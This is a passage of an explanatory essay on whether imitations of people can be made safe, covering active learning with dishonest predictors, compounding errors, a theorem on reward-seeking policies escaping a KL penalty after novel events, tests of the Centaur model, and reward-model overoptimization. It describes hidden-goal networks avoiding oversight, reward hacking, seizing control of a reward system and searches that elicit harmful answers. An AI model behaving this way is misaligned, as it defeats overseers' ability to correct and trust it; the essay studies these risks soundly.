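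A longer list is more likely to include a good match, but nobody could run the calculation. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, and a good model of a pharmacist would surely be longer. Restricting the list to programs that run quickly makes the imitator computable in principle, but still far from practical. Real systems can use only a few neural networks.

Someone also has to be on call for as long as the imitator runs. The pharmacist can wait until evening to answer a question about next week's order, but an imitator that drives a car may need an answer in less than a second. Other researchers have since proved guarantees for learners that have nobody to ask, but under stronger assumptions, and these learners need a safe default action, such as doing nothing. Doing nothing is safe when the question is about restocking, but not when a customer is having an allergic reaction.

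Interruptions burden the person too. In one robot-learning method that Cohen and colleagues review, the imitator starts asking for help when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. The person answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

### Whether the machine should choose the questions

Yudkowsky objected to letting an untrusted superintelligence choose questions to ask people in order to learn how they behave. He thought it should learn only from examples. A question is a message to a person, and a system that understands that person well might choose one that misleads them or gets them to reveal something useful.

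How far this objection applies depends on the design. Some imitators in the robotics literature can ask the person at any time what she would do in any situation on a list, and Yudkowsky's worry applies to them directly. In Cohen and colleagues' paper, the world supplies the situation and a fixed rule determines the chance that the person deals with it, so the imitator never composes a question. A bad model in the set can affect when she steps in, because its predictions help determine θ, but it can't write to her. This makes its influence much narrower, though the imitator's own earlier actions may have helped create the situation she faces.

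A neural network that has learned when to ask the real person is less reassuring, because if it has a hidden goal, it can avoid asking when her answer would interfere with that goal. Asking is therefore useful for training a cooperative system, but it doesn't reliably reveal a hidden goal.

The objection also affects how much data is needed. Yudkowsky suspected that expelling each dishonest predictor might take the full 14 million day-long samples he had estimated. Christiano hoped for a small, fixed number, and added that even needing a million people wouldn't necessarily be a dealbreaker. Yudkowsky, however, thought that finding 100 people trustworthy enough to take part would be a huge demand.

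These estimates apply to different kinds of dishonesty. A predictor that is honest except in one situation, where it gives the person's real answer almost no probability, will probably fail the first time someone checks that situation. Yudkowsky's predictor, which moves only a millionth of its probability to fake messages, is much harder to catch.

When the imitator takes the minimum of its models' probabilities, it can be safe before the samples have exposed a bad model. Suppose its set contains Yudkowsky's predictor and the true model, which gives the fake messages no probability. The imitator then never sends a fake message. The two models differ by a millionth, so it refers about one message in a million to the real person. If the models start with equal weight, it takes about 32 million answers to push the predictor out of a set with α = 10⁻¹⁴. If each answer takes a day, that is about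 88,000 years of human thinking. The work is still needed, but it is spread over 32 trillion messages, and the system is protected in the meantime.

Yudkowsky also couldn't see how to compare predictors without writing out a probability for every message a person might send. The imitator has the same problem because it needs a minimum for every action. Developers could treat each word as a separate action, which cuts the list to the size of the vocabulary. The imitator might then stop mid-sentence and ask the pharmacist for her next word.

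### Spot checks

People can also check an imitation at intervals, whether or not it seems unsure. One commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested this for the simulated researcher who keeps reliving the same morning.

The restarts make such a check possible. If the simulated researcher begins each day with today's memories and a set of notes, the real researcher can read the same notes and work for a day, though she may not understand them. Nobody can check a simulation of Wentworth in 2050 by asking him what he would write, because the Wentworth of 2050 doesn't exist yet.

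Each check takes a researcher a day, and random checks reliably find only common faults. Suppose the researcher checks 110 randomly chosen days out of the roughly 11,000 in thirty years and finds nothing wrong. She can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.7% of the days went wrong, which still allows nearly 300 bad ones. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million clean checks. She would also have to recognise a bad day, which is hard because an honest researcher can do quite different things with the same notes.

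It matters where in a system people make these checks. A participant in a discussion of HCH pointed out that if the real person is always the manager at the top of the tree, the copies below get no fresh training on jobs such as preparing a spreadsheet for the manager. The suggested fix was to give the real person a sub-task whenever her answer would be informative enough.

### Recognising a strange question

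A practical imitation needs some substitute for the long list of models, such as a measure of how familiar a situation looks. In *SAFARI*, Di Palo and Johns (2020) built a robot that measures this while learning to move and stack objects from human demonstrations.

The robot has three neural networks. The first copies the person's actions, and the second predicts what will happen next. The third receives a description of a situation with random noise added and tries to remove the noise. It does this well for situations like those in the demonstrations and worse for others, so its error measures how strange a situation is.

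Before acting, the robot uses the first two networks to predict several steps ahead, then averages the third network's error over the predicted situations. During training, it stops and asks for a demonstration if the average exceeds a threshold, which the developers set at some multiple of the usual error on the training data. It then retrains on the new demonstration. Once in use, it stops if it predicts that it is heading into too unfamiliar a situation. Di Palo and Johns report that it performed better than a robot that passively received demonstrations, and that it could predict its own failures quickly.

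This is good evidence that asking at the right time helps a robot with a narrow task. But a situation can look familiar even when the training data doesn't settle what to do in it. A noise-removing network might flag a bottle with a label in a new alphabet, but it would be less likely to flag an ordinary letter asking for an unusual substitution.

Researchers have tested detectors on a problem of this kind, using the game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. When the coin moves, every part of the picture is still familiar, but the program's training doesn't settle whether its task is to reach the coin or the wall. Sophisticated detectors were ineffective at picking up the change. A simple rule of asking for help after working on a level for a while without finishing it did better. That rule suits a game in which failure wastes time, but it would miss an imitation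 that hands over the wrong medicine, because the imitation finishes its task promptly.

Developers can also train several networks and have the system ask the person when the networks disagree. This is the closest practical method to the imitator with a list of models, and Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which an imitator became more robust partly by deferring to the person in such cases. But a few networks are a small sample of the possible explanations. If only one training run in a thousand would produce a network with the right answer to a strange question, there is a 99% chance that none of ten networks will have it, and all ten may have learned to run to the right.

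A language model's probabilities are an easier signal to obtain. According to tests published in 2025, models trained only to predict text are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers they give with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Later training as an assistant damages this calibration, although higher confidence still goes with a better chance of being right. For an imitation, however, the right answer is whatever the person would say. A probability of 0.5 might mean that the pharmacist would waver or that the model knows too little about her, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

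Models can recognise some risky situations if developers ask them to. In another set of tests from 2025, language-model agents tended to carry on even when there was danger. When researchers told the agents that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out bad consequences, safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. That is a useful gain for one instruction, but the model still has to judge what is risky.

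All these methods are weaker against someone who searches for a question that the methods will miss. Suppose 60 of the wholesaler's thousand wordings get a wrongful "yes", and a detector catches 95% of those. About three remain, and the wholesaler needs only one. Di Palo and Johns' robot runs a mild version of this search against itself. As well as copying the person, it plans actions that should lead to situations with a low strangeness score, and it gives the plan a small weight in each movement. This normally brings it back to familiar situations. But if the score is wrongly low for some strange situations, the same planning could steer the robot towards them.

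In theory, the imitator with a full list of models has no such weakness. Its guarantees hold for any source of questions, including the wholesaler's software, provided that the software treats its answers and the pharmacist's alike. The guarantees are about how its answers compare with those she would give to the same wordings. A version with ten networks lacks this protection, because the software can search for a wording to which all ten give the same wrong answer. Networks with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the search may not take long. If each network independently made the mistake on 1% of wordings, all ten would make it on only one wording in 10^20.

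## What an imitation does in a situation without precedent

Most strange questions put to an imitation arise without anyone searching for them. For example, a new disease may appear, or the imitation's own earlier replies may take a conversation somewhere the person it imitates never went. Cohen and Hutter expect a good imitation to handle such cases roughly as the person would, but Yudkowsky and Krueger doubt it. The theory gives some support to each side, and experiments on models of people have begun to test this directly.

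### How small slips grow

Suppose the pharmacist's imitation writes 100 emails to settle a dispute with a wholesaler. Each email has a 0.001 chance of containing something she wouldn't write, as long as the thread is like those she would produce herself. If a bad email had no effect on later ones, we would expect 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 bad emails per dispute. But the wholesaler replies to the bad email, so the imitation writes its next one in a thread unlike any in her record, where its error rate could be much higher.

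Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe this as compounding errors in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If an imitation makes T decisions in a row and errs at an average rate of ε in situations the person encountered, it can make up to T²ε mistakes when it acts alone. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with Tε = 0.1 if the errors did not compound.

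The worst case can occur. Suppose the imitation has a 10% chance of getting the first of 100 emails wrong, but would write the other 99 perfectly in a normal thread. Its average error rate is still 0.001. If a bad first email makes every later one go wrong too, the expected number of bad emails is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the risk is instead spread evenly across the emails and the imitation never recovers from a mistake, the expected number is about 4.9.

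The harm an imitation's mistakes do depends largely on whether they can be corrected. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the person being imitated takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is then at most uTε. If the pharmacist could always repair a thread so that a mistake added no more loss than three bad emails, the limit would be 0.3. But ε must then be the error rate in the situations the imitation itself gets into, and the pharmacist's record gives little information about those.

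The DAgger method collects data on situations missing from the record of a person's behaviour. Developers run the imitation, note the situations it reaches, ask the person what she would do in each, add her answers to the record and retrain. After enough rounds, the record covers the imitation's typical mistakes. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger worked better than earlier methods.

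*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the T² growth, even one that can consult the person during training. Foster and colleagues later showed that, when the model is trained with log loss, the expected penalty grows only in proportion to T under two assumptions. One of the candidate models must match the person exactly, and the person must follow one rule throughout the task, so that a longer task does not mean more rules to learn. If the total penalty for a task also has a fixed ceiling, the bound does not grow with T at all.

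The reason is that log loss can be applied to whole threads. If the pharmacist's record held a million complete threads and there were 2^1000 candidate models, the earlier bound of 0.0014 on the squared Hellinger distance would apply to each thread as a whole. If threads were scored from 0 to 1 for quality, the imitation's average score would then be at most about 0.037 (the square root of 0.0014) below hers, whether a thread contained ten emails or ten thousand. Foster and colleagues tested imitations of programs that controlled a simulated walking robot and played an Atari game. As predicted, the imitations did no worse on longer tasks, though they were copying trained programs, not people.

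No neural network matches a person exactly, and without an exact match the growth in error returns. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give cases in which the best available model is very close to the person, but minimising log loss selects a worse one whose squared distance from the person grows with the length of the task. If the best model's squared distance were 0.001, the selected model's could be around 0.1 for a task of 100 steps, ignoring a constant factor. They also prove that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this in general. A different statistical method can, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

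These are worst cases, and a model that has read much of the internet may have seen plenty of people recover from awkward emails. The bounds also assume that the outside world behaves as it did when the pharmacist made her record, so they don't cover the first day of a new disease.

### Why a careful learner rules so little out

Data alone cannot determine what an imitation does in a situation without precedent. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. We learn that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must guess where it sends 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and equally many of them give each of the 19 possible answers. Most of us would guess 0, because "return the same number" is the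 simplest rule that fits, but a cubic formula fits the observations just as well and gives 9.

Any learner that does better than chance must therefore start by favouring some rules over others. Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian reasoning, treats every computer program as a hypothesis and again halves the starting weight for each extra bit of length. It can't be computed, but it shows what a learner with unlimited computing power and very few built-in assumptions would conclude.

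*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, argues that a learner of this kind must be uncertain about what the person it imitates would do in a new situation. The pharmacist has never worked through an epidemic, so some hypotheses that fit her record perfectly predict that she would give away the stock on the first day of one, and the imitator can't rule them out.

This matters when developers use a KL penalty to keep a reward-trained model near the imitation. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence doesn't obey this rule, so the assistant that copied one "yes" to a request for morphine could match the imitation and still be infinitely far from the pharmacist.

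Their main theorem, on "little constraint in novel situations", applies to any event E that has never happened before, such as the date first reading 1 January 2030. Once E occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest reward possible, by the imitator's own predictions, while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small for the rest of its existence. This holds regardless of the character of the person being imitated.

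The proof constructs rivals to each hypothesis about the person:

1. Take any hypothesis, such as the true description of the pharmacist, and write a copy of it. The copy predicts exactly the same behaviour until E occurs. After that, it predicts whatever a search for high reward recommends.
2. The copy is a longer program than the original. The extra length in bits is at most Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ). Here K means the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward, and v is the level of reward the search has to exceed. The imitator's probability for everything that has happened so far is ξ, and d is a fixed amount of code for running the search and switching over to it.
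3. The copy's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Before E, the two make identical predictions, so nothing in the record can change that ratio.
4. Every hypothesis has a copy like this. Together, the copies hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight when E occurs.
5. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. This means that the policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits.

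Adding up rewards takes very little code, and "the date reads 1 January 2030" is also short. Suppose Δ comes to 300 bits in all. This total counts only once, so if the assistant writes a million words, the average is 0.0003 bits per word. A limit on total divergence has to be fairly tight to prevent the switch, and a limit on the average per word may hardly restrict it.

The amount of data about the person does not appear in the bound, although more data would normally make the imitation safer. It matters only indirectly, because as more events happen, fewer simple ones remain that would be new. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing to happen to you last month with the simplest new thing in the second month of your life. Last month's probably takes longer to describe, but not by much. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come eventually grows more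 slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function, the logarithm of the logarithm in base two, rises only from about 4.3 to 5.6 when a record grows from a million answers to a million billion.

Another measure of distance would not obviously help either. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A limit of 0.01 on it would allow a 1% chance of something the person never does, even if the imitation of her were perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any act to which the imitation gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues recommend keeping KL divergence but measuring it from an imitator that hands doubtful decisions back to the person.

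The theorem is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward system. The optimiser must also be capable enough to find such a strategy.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, the version of Mixtral trained only to predict text. One copy played a student. The teacher was a second model, which started from Mixtral's predictions and was trained by reinforcement learning. Another program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these ratings over a conversation of 256 tokens, or word fragments.

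A fixed budget limited the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral in each conversation. The researchers trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) and four with 10 nats (about 14 bits). They discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned much less reward than the others.

The teachers learned to give empty replies. The student tends to respond with empty replies of its own, which the rating program scores as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies are short, so a great many fit into 256 tokens, and the teachers with the larger budget also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. They used most of the budget in the first few turns, because Mixtral predicts that empty replies will be followed by more empty replies. As conversations got longer, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with the smaller budget and rose with the larger one.

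Another language model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat teachers' 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat teachers' 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to selecting something that happens in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond with repeated silence to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts.

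The experiment confirms only part of the argument. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The proof requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence was simple for other reasons. The conversations also began normally, so the teacher did not have to wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment does show that an optimiser can easily push a good text predictor into simple behaviour that people rarely show.

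### An imitation with nothing on top

None of this shows that a plain imitation behaves badly in new situations. With Δ at 300 bits, the theorem guarantees the reward-seeking policy a share far too small to matter unless an optimiser selects for that policy. In the experiment, the plain imitation taught well, and the others did worse.

The theorem doesn't show that a plain imitation is safe either, because it gives a minimum probability of strange behaviour but no maximum. How the imitator usually behaves on the first day of an epidemic depends on which hypotheses have the most weight by then, which the theorem doesn't address.

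Real networks may also fail in the opposite way, by being overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate expert demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks' predicted uncertainty fell almost to zero in situations far from the demonstrations, where it should have risen. Such a network leaves an optimiser few unlikely options to exploit, but its confident guess may be wrong, and the user cannot tell this from its output.

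Ebtekar and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, which would make them more like the humble imitator. Rudner and colleagues' networks were small and produced movements, so we may learn little from them about language models. Researchers have to measure how uncertain a large model becomes about what a person would do in a new situation.

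People also disagree about how far the idea of "normal behaviour" extends to new situations. In the discussion under a forum post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter argued that wherever we can work out what deserves a reward, we can probably also work out what normal behaviour would look like. Another replied that we can judge rewards in more situations than that, since we can recognise that someone has cured malaria even if the cure involved steps none of us would have thought of. This seems right, and it means that an imitation may have the least human behaviour to copy in the cases where people most want its help.

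### Predicting 60,000 people

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But training on a broad collection of about 100,000 answers did not improve the model's accuracy on a separate set of factual questions, while training on answers to questions of that type improved it greatly. The model had learned ChatGPT's confident style and used it even on questions it could not answer correctly. Starting from a more capable model helped much more than adding imitation data.

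Centaur is a much larger test, and its subjects are people. Binz, Akata and colleagues took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). Training adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of Llama's own, so most of the information in Centaur comes from Llama.

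Each model's score is its average log loss, in natural units, when predicting a participant's next choice from the choices before it, so lower is better. Centaur's score of 0.44 means it typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and Llama's 0.58 corresponds to about 56%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
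| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, where training had two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores in different rows are hard to compare because some tasks offer more possible answers than others. The gap between Centaur and Llama is more informative. It is 0.14 in the familiar experiments and 0.12, 0.20 and 0.27 in the others, so what Centaur learned from people's choices helped about as much on new tasks as on old ones. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also reports good results on six more kinds of experiment that were not in the training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

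This is real evidence for the optimistic view, though the tasks were only moderately unfamiliar. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task the same, and Centaur had already seen tasks with fewer and with more than three slot machines. Logical reasoning was less familiar, and there Centaur typically gave the participant's answer a probability of about 19%, compared with Llama's 15%. These scores are also averages, so they would barely change if Centaur gave a small probability to an act that no participant would commit.

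### Left to its own choices

In those tests, Centaur's input included what the participant had actually done at every earlier step. An imitation that works alone has only its own earlier choices to build on, so its errors can compound.

A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still act very differently when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays a second machine 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it plays by itself, it never switches machines, even when its machine stops paying.

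Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur both at predicting choices and at playing alone. In one task, the first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the rates swapped after 50 turns. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, although a standard learning model, not people, had made those choices. When Centaur played alone, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random.

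The second task was also in Centaur's training data. In it, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted real participants' choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it did not show this effect when playing alone.

Binz and colleagues had used the same task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Playing alone, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. The two research groups looked at different statistics, and a model can match people's average score while failing to change its behaviour when they would. For someone relying on an imitation, that failure matters more than a difference in average score, because they most need the model to respond as the person would when circumstances change.

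Namazova and colleagues' third task was new to Centaur. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by a rule they have to discover, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. A specialised model did better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at doing the task on its own. Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did.

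Other critics changed the instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* removed crucial information from them, and Centaur still predicted people's choices much better than the specialised models. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and, in one version, instructed it always to output the letter J. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, though less well than with the proper instructions. The paper concludes that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices and does not really understand its instructions.

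That conclusion may be too strong for the J test. The text still contained the participant's earlier choices, many of which were not J. Those choices were evidence that the participant was ignoring the instruction, so a good predictor would also give answers other than J. A fairer test would also give the strange instruction to real people and compare their answers with the model's.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks beyond human ability. According to *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), a blog post that quotes press coverage of the tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. Centaur's training included a digit-memory task, so only the length of the list was unfamiliar. *Centaur: A model without a theory*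 attributes such behaviour to the absence of the basic limits on human thought. Training on how people perform with ordinary lists had not given Centaur a human memory limit.

This resembles Krueger's worry that a model might learn to plan as people do but without their limits. A superhuman memory for digits is harmless, but these tests don't measure whether a model's ambition would also exceed human limits.

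Some critics object mainly to Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental processes. A company that wants to forecast sales can ignore this objection as long as the forecasts are good. The objection matters more in situations nobody has tested, because the main reason to expect humanlike behaviour there would be that humanlike processes produce it.

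### A test that would settle it

Economic games allow a better test, because a small change in the rules produces a new problem. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19 and collect 39. If you expect them to think of that, you should ask for 18.

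*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) describes two variations of the game. In one, every number below 20 pays a flat 17 before any bonus, so going below 19 costs nothing extra. In the other, asking for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. There is no reason to expect a model that has only memorised published results for the original game to get these right.

In *General Social Agents* (2025), researchers fit artificial players to people's choices in an original game and check them on published variations. They then compare the players' choices with those of newly recruited participants in new games with different ranges of numbers. They argue that prompts based on a theory of how people reason, checked in this way, can predict behaviour in entirely new settings.

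A decisive experiment on imitations would extend this design. Researchers would fix a list of new situations in advance, ordered by how far they depart from the training data, so that nobody could pick the ones that made the model look good or bad. The people imitated would respond to every situation, and to some twice to measure their consistency, because an imitation can't be expected to predict people better than their consistency allows. The imitation would then work through the same situations alone, seeing only its own earlier choices.

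If an imitation's errors were no larger in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, or shrank steadily towards that level as models improved, it would be hard to keep doubting that imitation can handle ordinary novelty. If the errors grew as situations became less familiar, and better models did not help, that would be strong evidence against Cohen and Hutter's prediction.

The researchers would also have to count acts that the person would never commit, separately from ordinary errors. As with spot checks, this takes many trials. If 3,000 trials included no such act, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in a thousand. They could test both the pharmacist and her imitation with an unlocked morphine cabinet, or with a wholesaler who has overpaid and hasn't noticed. But they couldn't safely give her a real chance to take over the country, so they couldn't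 compare the imitation's behaviour with hers in that situation.

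## What happens when questions are optimised against the imitation

An imitation that handles new situations well may still fail on questions found by searching for its errors. Yudkowsky expects such searches to keep succeeding, whereas Christiano hopes that developers can train the imitation on its failures until new ones become hard to find. How fast a search turns a rare error into a typical one can partly be calculated, but it also depends on the nature of the errors, which researchers have studied in models of people's preferences, perception and conversation.

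### From one in a million to almost certain

Suppose that for one question in a million, the model imitating the pharmacist gives a harmful answer that she would not have given. If N questions are drawn independently from the training distribution, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

| Questions tried | Chance of at least one harmful departure |
|---|---|
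| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A pharmacy that asks 1,000 ordinary questions will probably never see a harmful departure, but a program that tries ten million will find about ten. If the program keeps the most extreme answer, that answer will almost surely be one of them.

This assumes that the harmful answers are also the extreme ones, since search makes an error typical only if the error helps an answer get selected. The wholesaler's software keeps the answer most favourable to its doubtful substitute. If a thousand honest answers are as favourable as the ten harmful ones, the software has about a 1% chance of keeping a harmful one, which is still ten thousand times the ordinary rate. If the harmful answers are no more favourable than the rest, the rate stays at one in a million however long the search runs.

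Developers can respond by making errors rarer. If they cut the error rate to a tenth, a blind search needs ten times as many tries to find one. But the developers also need ten times as many random checks to confirm the new rate, and a person has to judge each check. The wholesaler's software can score its own results, so it can usually run more tries than the developers can make checks.

### Why feedback makes search cheaper

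A combination lock with six dials has a million settings, and a thief who tries them blindly needs about half a million attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 60 attempts are enough, because the thief can solve one dial at a time. Both thieves achieve about 20 bits of optimisation, but the second does far less work.

An imitation often gives feedback that shows whether a failed attempt came closer to working. Its output may show that the probability of a "yes" has risen from 1% to 3%, and even without the number, a hesitant refusal is more informative than a flat one. A search can keep each change that helps and build on it. Someone with access to the network's internals can use calculus to work out how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, then change all the parts at once.

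Even if an imitation fails on only one question in a million, a search may find a failure in fewer than a million tries, because it can use each answer to choose the next question. This feedback helps most when the answers get gradually worse as the question approaches the bad one. It doesn't help if the imitation fails on a single exact phrase and answers normally on every neighbouring question. Developers can't tell from the average error rate which of these cases they are dealing with.

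### Searching without meaning to

People can optimise questions against an imitation without wanting a harmful answer. A clinic's receptionist who wants an early refill for a patient may ask the pharmacist's imitation, get a refusal and reword the request. If 2% of wordings get a "yes" that the pharmacist would not have given, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 33% chance of getting at least one. The pharmacist would remember the earlier requests and grow suspicious, but an imitation that starts each conversation afresh has no record of them.

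The search can also spread across many people. If a thousand receptionists each try two wordings and pass on the ones that work, they will soon share a template that represents about 11 bits of selection, although none of them will feel they have been searching.

In an amplification tree, the copies write each other's questions. A copy that asks what the person would ask applies no selection, even if the question is unusual. But a copy might phrase a sub-question eight ways and send only the most useful-looking answer back up the tree, which is about 3 bits of selection. If copies at ten successive levels all do this and favour the same kind of answer, the selection along that path can reach 30 bits, equivalent to picking one option from a billion. Developers would add more selection if they trained the copies to make the whole tree's final answer score well, because training would then favour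 sub-questions for their effect on the copies below.

Training another system against an imitation is the most common case, and the one with the best measurements.

### Choosing answers with a model of human preference

A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. It imitates a human judge on this one kind of question, and developers use its scores to select or train for answers people will like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise too heavily for those scores.

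Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because asking people about every answer would have cost too much. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" models on the rest. Then they had a language model write n answers to a prompt, kept the one the proxy scored highest, and checked its gold score.

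As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. For this kind of selection the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

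R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if choosing among 19 answers gave the best results, choosing among about 8,100 would wipe out the gain, even though the proxy score would still be rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If the proxy's score were just true quality plus independent noise that followed a bell curve, quality wouldn't fall, because answers with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggested. With equal amounts of variation in quality and noise, half of each gain in score would be real.

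Quality can also stop improving if the errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. The highest scores then go mostly to answers with enormous errors. The one-in-a-million departure is such an error: it does little harm on average but determines which answer a search selects. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, a method that estimates the shape of the tail and uses it to decide how cautiously to select answers.

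The experiment also bears on Christiano's plan to retrain on whatever the search turns up. Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to cover k rounds of training, with fresh human judgements and a new proxy for each round. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. The formula then becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Under this formula, the distance at which R peaks is proportional to k, so ten rounds of retraining would let developers move ten times as far before the gold score began to fall. That favours Christiano's position, but it is an untested extrapolation, and the paper says it can hold only up to some number of rounds. The paper also warns that a more capable system might manipulate the proxy deliberately, which could break the trends completely.

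### How far the data lets a search go

Later work has found the same problem in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three reward models by using each to choose among up to 405 answers. The standard model scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model gave the standard model's choices the lowest scores. A reward model designed to be more robust did best.

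Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of human judgement can support. In their mathematical model, the true qualities of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the selected answers may diverge from the original ones by at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

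σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term limits what selection can achieve even with a perfect judge. The other term comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. The best anyone can do is pick the best of the relevant answers that were compared. Searching harder doesn't improve the result, and with a real proxy it may make it worse.

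This limit rises very slowly with more data. If every answer is relevant, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew with the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, growth with ln M fitted almost as well, but growth with M or its square root fitted much worse. The slow growth is well supported, though its exact form is less certain. The gold scores came from a model rather than from people, and the researchers list a test with human preferences as future work.

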